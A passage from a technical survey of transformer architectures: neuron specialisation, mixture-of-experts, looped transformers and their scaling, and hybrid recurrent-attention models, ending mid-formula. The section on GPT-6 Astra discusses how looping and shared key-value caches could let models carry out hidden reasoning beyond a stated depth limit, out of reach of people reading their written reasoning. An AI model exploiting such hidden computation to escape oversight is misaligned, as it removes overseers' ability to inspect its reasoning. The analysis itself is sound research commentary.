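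For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A program that sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps produced groups that largely matched the four domains.

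They then tested whether the neurons matter by replacing the activations of one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task. The replacements were the activations those neurons would have on that different task's alternative question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
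|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in accuracy loss is statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning.

The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers rather than in separate blocks. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in early layers. Neurons therefore specialise by subject mainly across the model's width, while the stages follow one another along its depth.

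This modularity is limited. Two random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. Two tasks in the same domain, with an overlap of 12.9%, have only about 23% of their top neurons in common. The contrast between same-domain and different-domain tasks also shrinks as the lists get longer. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps are 14.1% and 10.2% respectively, although some of this convergence is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets.

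The size of the accuracy losses also depends on the method, because the swapped-in activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping activations lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 33 points, while setting the neurons to their average activation lowered it by only 8 and setting them to zero by 6. The losses were still larger within domains than across them.

Han and colleagues checked whether the tasks in a domain share neurons only because they use similar words. They grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was, and these groups matched the four domains much less well than the groups based on shared neurons. They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It handles the language tasks well but fails at the reasoning tasks, usually giving the same answer to both questions in a pair. Its neurons separated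 language from the three kinds of reasoning, but barely separated those three from each other.

The GPT-2 result shows that the questions alone don't produce the pattern. We can conclude less from it about whether good reasoning requires separate neurons, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, data and training. Also, if a model ignores the detail that changes the answer, the method has little reasoning to locate.

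Some of the overlap within physical reasoning may also come from question format, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Zhou and colleagues found that format alone affects which neurons matter. On the same subject, multiple-choice and free-text inputs shared 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%.

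Han and colleagues suggest that training separates the domains because this prevents interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of people's motives all at once, and results stored in the same neurons could get mixed up. Separate neurons would also let training improve one skill without disturbing another. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Training does not penalise a model for having many active neurons, so saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in brains, cannot be the reason here.

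### What experts specialise in

Researchers have had trouble finding experts that specialize in subjects such as medicine or law in mixture-of-experts models. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models rely on regardless of domain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that the choice of expert reflects the geometry of the tokens' vectors. These vectors are the router's only input, and their geometry may or may not match subject matter.

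Experts do specialise, but each in an odd collection of narrow things. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's vectors into many narrow features, and found the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features would all fall into a single group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each expert's features fell into 11 groups on average.

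Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for this. First, unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference. Second, the router has to use the experts about equally, so when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason is weaker for OLMoE, a smaller open model with a similar result, because its batches contained 4 million tokens and probably covered many subjects.

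Some jobs are purely mechanical. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that each expert in OLMoE's late layers promotes a narrow set of tokens. It describes experts that perform operations such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Specialisation by subject becomes visible at the level of single neurons. Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on a given domain, such as medicine, code or Chinese text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Each domain's neurons are spread over many experts, but 13–23% of the experts hold most of the neurons that only one domain uses, and the router sends those experts more of that domain's tokens. This uneven spread explains how one study can find experts that favour a domain while another finds no clear boundaries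 between them.

### Specialised neurons and different mechanisms

All of these specialized parts are of the same kind. A neuron for arithmetic and a neuron for emotions do the same calculation with different weights. Brains, by contrast, have many types of cell. A critic could accept every result above and still object that dividing work among similar parts differs from having parts that work in different ways.

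The objection is strongest where a job needs an operation that the block lacks. A model can't remember last week's conversation if its weights stay fixed and it stores nothing outside them, however its neurons divide the work. For many other jobs, though, the same objection would wrongly rule out computers, which run very different programs on a few kinds of logic gate. Transformers that write out enough steps can compute anything a computer can. A new kind of part might still make some skills easier to learn, or let a model learn them with less computation.

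Disabling neurons in a finished model shows only that the model relies on the parts it has, so it cannot settle this. A proper test would involve training at least three models from scratch with the same data, parameter count and compute. The first would be an ordinary transformer. The second would have the same parts, but its training would push the neurons for different domains further apart. The third would replace some of the blocks with a different mechanism, such as a recurrent memory. The tests should include inputs longer than any in training, such as long lists of swaps, because a missing mechanism is most likely to show there.

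If the model with extra separation caught up with the one with a new mechanism, specialisation would be enough. If the new mechanism kept its lead as the models grew, the kind of part would matter. Each design would need its own tuned learning rate.

There is already some evidence on forcing parts of a model to do separate jobs. Han and colleagues cite a mixture-of-experts model whose developers trained its experts to specialise along the lines of brain networks. The model became easier to interpret and steer and kept its reasoning performance, but they do not report that it reasoned better.

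## Running the same layers several times

Giving the middle layers of Llama 2 7B identical weights ruined the model, but it had been trained with different weights in each layer. A looped transformer is trained from the start to run one set of layers several times in every forward pass, so it can learn weights that are useful to repeat. Each extra loop adds serial steps without adding parameters. Looping should therefore help if transformers are held back by a shortage of serial steps, and hurt if they depend on having many separately trained layers.

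### One forward pass with four loops

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use a typical design. Their version with four loops processes the text in three parts:

1. Two opening layers run once.
2. A shared block of four layers runs four times. Before each run, a learned matrix combines the block's latest output with the output of the opening layers, so the original input stays available throughout.
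3. Two closing layers run once and produce the prediction.

Each token passes through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, but the model stores only eight. If $e$ is the output of the opening layers, $h_t$ the state after $t$ loops, $M$ the matrix that combines them and $F$ the shared block, then each loop computes

$$h_{t+1}=F\big(M\,[h_t,\,e]\big)$$

Separate opening and closing layers make sense given the stages that Lad and colleagues describe, because a model probably needs to join the pieces of a word and sharpen its final prediction only once each.

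Other designs loop differently. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole stack and feeds in the input only at the beginning. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs each layer twice before the next, so three layers run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

Developers also have to choose the number of loops, and the simplest option is to fix it. Kohli and colleagues also tried drawing a random number between 2 and 8 for each training batch, which keeps the block from depending on a particular number of loops. Others match the number of loops to the length of the problem, but this works only if length predicts how much computation the problem needs.

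A trained model can also stop looping by itself. After each loop, it computes its probabilities for the next token, and it stops once they hardly change. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped the model too early, because the probabilities can stay the same for a while even when they are still spread over several tokens. The rule worked better when the model also had to give its answer a high probability.

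### From the Universal Transformer to Loopie

The Universal Transformer, introduced by Dehghani and colleagues in 2019, applied shared layers repeatedly and could adapt the amount of computation. Later researchers tested looped models mostly on small, artificial tasks, and large language models of this kind appeared only in 2025. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, with 32 loops. The two Ouro models, by Zhu and colleagues, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and use four loops.

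Ouro and Huginn both did well for their size, often matching much larger ordinary models. But comparing models by parameter count favors them, because running a layer four times takes as much computation as running four different layers once. Gao and colleagues argue that the larger Ouro model should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The second figure is too high, since Huginn's opening and closing layers run only once, but they are right to compare models by computation.

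Loopie, which Gao and colleagues released in July 2026, has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token, and uses only two loops. So the largest published looped models have moved towards fewer loops.

### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much a loop adds compared with new layers. They trained 116 models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops, where a model with one loop is an ordinary transformer. In the main experiment, every model had 20 layers' worth of computation, so models with more loops had a smaller shared block, with eight layers for two loops, four layers for four loops and two layers for eight loops. At a given width, the models therefore needed nearly the same computation per token but had very different numbers of parameters.

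They then fitted a version of the usual scaling law:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{\big(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\big)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the loop, and $r$ is the number of loops. The expression in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text. If φ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new one, while if φ were 0, every loop after the first would add nothing.

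The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At this value, a block that runs four times is worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks, and one that runs eight times is worth 2.6.

Take a model of width 640 with four loops. Its opening and closing layers have 19.7 million parameters, and its looped part has 20.5 million. The effective count is

$$19.7+4^{0.46}\times 20.5\approx 58\text{ million}$$

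The model stores about 40 million parameters and performs like an ordinary one with 58 million. But it takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary one with 98 million, which would have a lower loss. Schwethelm and colleagues give a larger example with similar proportions, in which a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

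Looping therefore saves memory for weights but wastes computation, at least by this measure. The news article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but did not name the studies. Savings that large are plausible for parameters, but the measurements of Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that looped transformers need more computation than standard ones to perform equally well.

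At the best model size for each compute budget, the looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. These models were small, so Schwethelm and colleagues tested whether the penalty would disappear at larger scale. They trained one ordinary model and one with four loops using about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs, and the looped model's loss was still 0.061 higher.

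### Training changes the value of a loop

The exponent φ depends on how the loops are trained and connected. Developers of looped models often save computation with truncated backpropagation, which sends the training signal back through only the last few loops. Schwethelm and colleagues used four loops and sent the signal back through the last two. This saved about 30% of the training computation, which allowed training on more text with the same compute budget, and the loss fell. But φ dropped to 0.38, from 0.45 in matching ordinary looped runs. The early loops apparently learned less without a direct signal.

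Hyper-connections, the parallel residual streams that some ordinary transformers use between layers, had the opposite effect. With two streams carrying information from one loop to the next, φ rose to 0.65. A block run four times was then worth about 2.5 different blocks instead of 1.9. At some budgets, the models with two loops matched or beat the ordinary ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary models had no hyper-connections, which might have improved them too.

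So 0.46 describes one recipe. It is evidence that simple looping uses computation badly, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on looped models.

### How Loopie beat an ordinary model

Gao and colleagues report that a looped model can outperform an ordinary one when both get the same training budget. They trained a looped model, Loopie, and an ordinary mixture-of-experts transformer of 30 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens each. Loopie started behind, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead on the average of eight tests.

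This seems to contradict the scaling law because the two studies define an equal budget differently. Schwethelm and colleagues matched the number of arithmetic operations, while Gao and colleagues matched training time on the same hardware.

The difference comes from memory. Loopie stores fewer layers, and it saves the intermediate results needed for the backward pass only once for both runs of a layer. Its developers used the freed memory to process twice as many sequences at once on each processor, which kept the hardware busier. They then used the time saved to train a larger model. Loopie has 27 layers of width 2,304 and runs each of them twice, while the ordinary model has 48 layers of width 2,048. Loopie therefore does about 42% more arithmetic in its blocks for the same training time.

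With φ = 0.46, the law predicts roughly a tie between Loopie and the ordinary model. Based on width and number of layers, Loopie's stored blocks are 71% as large as the ordinary model's. Running everything twice multiplies their effective size by 2^0.46 ≈ 1.38, which brings the total to 98%. This calculation is rough because Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the law to much smaller models without experts, but it suggests that most of what Loopie needed to catch up came from better use of the hardware. The same method might therefore help less on processors with memory to spare.

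The order of repetition also seems to matter. In a smaller Loopie model, running each layer twice in a row did slightly worse at first than repeating the whole stack, but better after about 1.2 trillion tokens. This may be because both runs of a layer then receive similar inputs. If a 48-layer stack is repeated instead, its third layer runs once near the beginning and again 48 layers later, when the vectors may look quite different.

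Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because further loops brought much smaller gains. When training compute is the main constraint, they found it better to use the remaining compute for width, separate layers or data.

### Why loops may help reasoning more than recall

Average loss could hide a benefit for reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models of equal depth on 250 billion tokens. According to Kohli and colleagues' summary, the looped models had a stronger bias towards reasoning but were worse at memorising and predicting text. In comparisons with matched compute, looped models also did worse than ordinary ones on factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests.

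Looped models lose knowledge because memorising unrelated facts takes parameters, and they have fewer parameters than unlooped models at equal compute. Running the same weights again doesn't increase the number of facts they can store.

But looping can make the stored facts easier to combine. To answer "Who was married to the performer of the song 'Imagine'?", a model must first find that the performer is John Lennon and then find his spouse, Yoko Ono. If an ordinary transformer stores both facts only in its early layers, it has already passed the layers that hold the second fact by the time it identifies Lennon. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can retrieve the second fact in the next loop.

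Kohli and colleagues tested this with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The models learned all the facts, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a training question that combined two facts. The test questions combined only facts from that 5%. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely. A model that ran the same four layers twice learned to answer many of the questions, but only after thousands of passes through the training data.

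Extra depth alone was not enough. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as the four-layer model with two loops, often found the middle entity but could not complete the second step. Training had not required its later layers to store the facts needed for that step, so they had not learned them.

This is a clear advantage, but in an artificial setting. Real training text mentions many facts in many combinations, so an ordinary model is more likely to learn to store them where later layers can use them. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between their looped and ordinary language models on maths problems or simple reasoning tasks, though the models may have been too small to show one. Looping worsened results on knowledge tests, but less than it worsened overall loss: the exponent was below 1 for both, but higher for knowledge tests.

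### Loops compared with written steps

A chain of thought also adds serial steps, but loops can do more in parallel.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a task as a network of small operations, some of which depend on the results of others. The network's size is its number of operations, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. They prove that a looped transformer can complete the task in a number of loops proportional to the depth, while a model that writes one result at a time can complete it in a number of steps proportional to the size.

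Tracking the 1,024 swaps of five objects would therefore take about 10 loops, one for each round of pairing, compared with about 1,000 written steps. Looping also has an advantage on harder classes of problems. Xu and Sato show that if the number of loops grows as (log n)^k for an input of length n, looped transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC^k. This class allows threshold circuits of that depth, just as TC0 allows constant depth. With the same number of written steps, a transformer cannot get beyond TC^(k−1). Their proof lets the model's width grow with the input and allows a different model for each input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that looping can track a fixed number of states under weaker assumptions.

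A loop in this theory takes more computation than a written step, because it recomputes the vectors of the whole text, while a written step computes only one new token and reuses stored keys and values for the rest. Xu and Sato defend comparing equal numbers of loops and written steps by arguing that the two can take about the same time, since modern processors handle the extra parallel work efficiently.

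One advantage of written steps is randomness, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Randomness can help with problems such as counting the ways to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. Exact counting of this kind is generally intractable, but for some problems a program can get a reliable estimate by generating random examples. Xu and Sato prove that models with written steps can use such methods, including in cases where a looped model that makes no random choices cannot get the exact count.

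Writing text also gives a model more memory. Every written token adds a position that later steps can read, while each loop updates the same set of vectors. A model may therefore need to write out a long calculation with many intermediate results, even if it can loop any number of times.

Developers can combine looping with written reasoning because a looped language model still writes tokens. It can do parallel work inside each pass and record intermediate results in the text.

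### How far extra loops can carry a trained model

An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, but a looped model can repeat its layers more times than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues tested whether this lets it solve harder problems. They trained models to follow chains of up to 12 facts without writing out intermediate steps. With extra loops at test time, a model trained with six loops could follow chains of 14 facts, and one trained with eight could follow chains of 19. Without the extra loops, the models could not follow chains meaningfully longer than those in training.

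Another of their experiments suggests that the models had learned a general rule. Training began with short chains and added longer ones only after the model had mastered those. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps before it could handle chains of four facts. After that, each additional fact took only a few thousand steps.

But as the model ran more loops, the gap between its score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one grew and then shrank, on easy chains as well as hard ones. Researchers call this overthinking. Training with random numbers of loops slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On chains longer than those in training, running more than about 15 loops brought no further gains.

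Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside small looped models to find out what goes wrong. In one design, the model keeps its current answer at the last position, works through the list of relations one by one, and marks the ones it has used. When they replaced the state of an unused relation with its later, used state, the model usually skipped that relation, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back the difference between the "unused" and "used" states raised accuracy to 93.8%, even at a step beyond the longest chain in training.

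On very long chains, these marks and the stored answer become less reliable. The models rarely correct a mistake, so one wrong intermediate result tends to make the later ones wrong too. They also sometimes reach the right answer by skipping some intermediate results, so success on longer problems doesn't prove that a model has learned the full calculation.

#### A case that can be worked out exactly

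Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, prove why a model can fail with either too few or too many loops. The model's task is to find which points in a network are connected, directly or through other points. They reduce the transformer to a single attention step and remove the softmax, feed-forward step and residual stream so that they can calculate what training will produce.

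Let $P$ be a matrix that spreads information from each point to its neighbours, and let $E$ be a matrix whose entries are all equal. After $t$ loops, the model's output is

$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\big(P^{3^t}-E\big)$$

Each loop triples the number of spreading steps, from 3 to 9 to 27 and so on. The model learns the number γ. If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would keep spreading information without making the output worse. But when there are too few training loops to finish the spreading, the model can reduce its error slightly by moving its output towards the uniform matrix $E$, so it learns a γ just below 1.

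Yang and colleagues train a model with three loops on eight separate chains of four points, then test it on two separate chains of 16. With six loops it gets every connection right, but with too few or too many it makes errors. Six loops make 729 spreading steps, which is enough for information to reach the ends of the longer chains.

Applying their formulas to this example, we find that the part of the output that depends on the network keeps 99.4% of its strength after six loops, about 60% after ten and 22% after eleven. After eleven loops, the output is so close to uniform that points on different chains look connected. If the model counts a pair as connected when its score exceeds one half, the formulas guarantee correct answers from six loops to ten.

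Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens this range, though it can also slow training. Real looped transformers are more complicated, so their range can't be calculated this way. But the example shows how a bias too small to notice in training can grow with every loop.

### Two small models and a puzzle test

Looped models attracted attention in 2025 for their results on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that use coloured-grid puzzles. In the early versions, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of one grid changing into another, then apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had only 27 million parameters, but its developers reported a score of about 40% on the first version, ahead of several much larger language models. They compared its two looped modules, one that updates often and one that updates slowly, to fast and slow processing in the brain.

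The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured a score of 32% on puzzles it had kept private. It then changed parts of the system to see which mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revised its whole answer, mattered much more, as did training on the test puzzles' example grids. These results therefore support repeated revision but provide little evidence for the two-speed design.

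The Tiny Recursive Model, which followed in October 2025, fits that conclusion. It replaced the two separate modules with one two-layer network of about 7 million parameters, and scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second.

Gao and colleagues cite both models as evidence that looping helps with abstract rules. That may be true for puzzles of this kind, but neither model is general, since each is trained on one type of puzzle and cannot hold a conversation or write a program. General-purpose models have also overtaken them. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

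### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Astra may be a looped transformer. On September 1, 2026, shortly before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used an unusual technique to improve it. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the next day that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the long excerpt of his reply quoted in the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), he neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would confirm that Astra uses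 loops. Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details about the architecture. A week later, after Astra's release, Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors".

The statement about depth could describe either design, because a model with 32 layers that run twice has about the same depth as an ordinary one with 64. The statement also doesn't give an absolute depth, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers. The blog post's figure of three or four loops for Astra is a guess. Pachocki's statement does not establish how many loops there are, which layers they include or whether OpenAI could increase the number after training.

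Safety researchers worry that more loops would let models do more reasoning that people cannot read. Raschka points out that looping does not by itself remove the written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger can also reduce how much reasoning it needs to write out.

A limit on loops per token could also mislead, because it doesn't always limit the length of the hidden computation. In an ordinary transformer, information can get from the late layers back to the early ones only through a written token. A looped model can send information back without writing a token if it saves memory by sharing stored keys and values between loops. Suppose a model runs ten loops but stores keys and values for only five, so that the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop then reads results from the previous token's sixth loop. The hidden computation can therefore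 continue from token to token, even though no token gets more than ten loops.

The blog post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) describes this possibility, which Huginn's design allows. The post found no direct evidence that Astra works this way, but when models had to do arithmetic without writing any reasoning, Astra managed about three times as many steps as the others. One of the tests used only additions, subtractions and a similar operation on bits, which makes it harder to guess the result without doing the steps.

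Either looping or better training could explain the result. Ordinary models seem to leave much of their depth unused on arithmetic, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. A model that learned to use more of its layers could do many more steps in a row without adding any.

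## Stacks that mix different kinds of block

In every design covered so far, the blocks move information between tokens mainly by attention. A hybrid stack replaces attention in some blocks with another mechanism, usually a recurrent layer, and leaves the feed-forward steps unchanged. If relying on one kind of block limits transformers, a hybrid should do better than a transformer trained on the same data.

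### A memory of fixed size

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it has read. A recurrent layer keeps a single matrix S, changes it a little at each token, and doesn't store the token itself. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's vector, much as attention does. Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent layer of the "state-space" family, then performs roughly this update:

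$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_tq_t$$

The term $v_tk_t^{\top}$ is a matrix that holds the product of each entry of $v_t$ with each entry of $k_t$. If $k_t$ has length 1, multiplying this matrix by $k_t$ gives back $v_t$, so the layer has stored $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$, which the layer computes from the current token, lies between 0 and 1 and makes older contents fade. The output $y_t$ is what the memory returns for the query.

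Simple addition goes wrong when the same key comes up twice. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, and nothing has faded, a query for x returns 8. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced a layer, Gated DeltaNet, that first reads what the memory holds under the key and then writes only the difference. In the form that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses, the update is

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

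With α and β both equal to 1, the memory returns 3, the difference is 2, and adding it gives 5. A smaller β writes only part of the correction. Kimi Delta Attention, a later variant, fades each dimension of the key at its own rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that switching to it from Gated DeltaNet lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function to their state at every token, so training had to go through a text in order. The updates above are linear in S, so two consecutive updates can combine into one before the state is known, just as two swaps combine into one rearrangement. Training can therefore process a long text largely in parallel.

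### What each mechanism does badly

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory of recurrent and attention layers. A Gated DeltaNet layer in its 7-billion-parameter model holds 0.55 million numbers, however long the text is, while a full attention layer with 32 heads holds 268 million after 32,768 tokens. Each recurrent head has keys of 96 numbers, so it can keep at most 96 arbitrary values perfectly separate, and any further entries disturb old ones.

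This makes recurrent layers bad at exact recall. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to read a list of bits and report the one at a given position. With 128 bits, a purely recurrent model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while a transformer stayed nearly perfect.

The results reversed when the models had to follow a few variables through a long series of updates, a task like tracking the five objects. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent model's stayed near perfect. The recurrent model doesn't need a pairing method because its memory holds the current state and each token updates it once.

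This ability depends on letting β go up to 2 instead of 1, a setting known as allowing negative eigenvalues. Suppose two slots in the memory hold 3 and 7, and the key is (1, −1)/√2, which picks out the difference between them. If β can't exceed 1 and there is nothing new to write, the layer can only shrink that difference, at most until both slots hold 5. If β can reach 2, the layer can reverse the difference and so swap the two values. With β limited to 1, the recurrent model's accuracy after 128 updates was 22%, compared with 20% for guessing among five values.

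Attention's other weakness is that it is slow on long texts. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recurrent layers become faster than attention at about 8,000 tokens.

### How much attention hybrids keep

Jamba, released by AI21 Labs in 2024 with 52 billion parameters, was an early large hybrid. In its developers' smaller experiments, a pure Mamba model often ignored the answer format shown in the prompt, replying "Very Good" when the examples used only "Positive" and "Negative". Adding one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers largely fixed this. Later hybrids have mostly kept somewhat more attention:

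| Model | Recurrent layer | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | Mamba | 1 in 8 |
| Nemotron-H 8B (2025) | Mamba-2 | 1 in 7 |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Gated DeltaNet | 12 of 48 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 10 of 40, 12 of 48 or 15 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |

The Qwen3.5 figures are for three sizes of the model. Merrill and colleagues put attention at 8% of Nemotron-H's layers, but they count feed-forward steps as separate layers, and the table leaves those steps out.

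In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several ratios of recurrent to attention layers with the same training compute. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.66 with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. With attention alone it was 5.77, a loss about 0.02 higher than the best mixture's. The mixtures with attention in one half, one quarter or one eighth of their layers therefore did better than an ordinary transformer, but the one with attention in only one sixteenth did worse.

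Merrill and colleagues also found that a three-to-one ratio worked best at a billion parameters, though the exact ratio mattered less than mixing block types at all. Spreading the attention layers evenly worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle. They suggest that an even spread gives every part of the stack access to the whole text.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo Hybrid 7B to be as similar as possible to its earlier transformer, Olmo 3 7B, and trained both on about 6 trillion tokens. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attended only to the last 4,096 tokens, and the rest attended to all the preceding text. The hybrid replaced the short-range layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer. Both models have the same share of full-attention layers, so the experiment compares recurrence with short-range attention.

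The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The table gives average scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter second stage on selected data.

| Tests | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
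| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid did worse on code and question answering after pretraining. That comparison is cleaner than the later one, because in the second stage the hybrid used a different selection of data and twice the batch size.

On RULER, which tests the use of long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of that gap comes from the two models using different methods to adapt to long texts. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

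Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers and hybrids of 60 million to 1 billion parameters under matched conditions and fitted the usual scaling law to each. With the exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient B of the data term was 94.9 for transformers and 83.7 for hybrids, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The data term falls so slowly with more data that a transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make up for the hybrid's 12% lower coefficient. The other coefficients did not clearly differ. At 10²² operations, a much larger budget than in these experiments, the hybrid's projected total loss was 0.042 lower, but the uncertainty range includes zero.

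### Kimi Linear against full attention

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with mixture-of-experts models of 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They trained each model on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The hybrid scored 73.8 on MMLU and 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, while the full-attention model scored 71.6 and 47.2. Both models scored 54.7 on competition maths.

Mixing layer types was not enough by itself to improve long-text performance. Across a set of long-text tests, the hybrid averaged 54.5 and full attention 52.2, but this hybrid had no position encoding in its attention layers and relied on its recurrent layers for word order. With ordinary position encoding it averaged 51.8, and a hybrid built with Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.2, both slightly below full attention.

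### Does greater expressivity explain the gains?

Merrill and colleagues started from theory, with a program that stores a long list of bits, keeps positions in that list in five variables, swaps the variables many times, and finally looks up the bit that one of them points to. A fixed-depth transformer can't follow the swaps for inputs of every length, assuming TC0 differs from NC1. A recurrent model can't remember an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid can do both, using recurrent layers to follow the swaps and an attention layer to look up the bit. In their experiments, small hybrids stayed essentially perfect as the task got harder, while pure transformers and pure recurrent models got worse. They also prove that a hybrid with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in NC1 if padding tokens are allowed.

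But why would this help with a multiple-choice test about history? Their answer treats text as a mixture of many separate skills, some common and some rare, each of which a model learns after seeing it often enough. A skill that the architecture can express takes T examples. One that it can't express takes a larger number T′, because the model has to memorise cases instead of learning a rule. If a fraction ε of skills is inexpressible, and the model still learns them fully in the end, the data coefficient is

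$$B\;\propto\;(1-\varepsilon)\,T^{\,\beta}+\varepsilon\,T'^{\,\beta}$$

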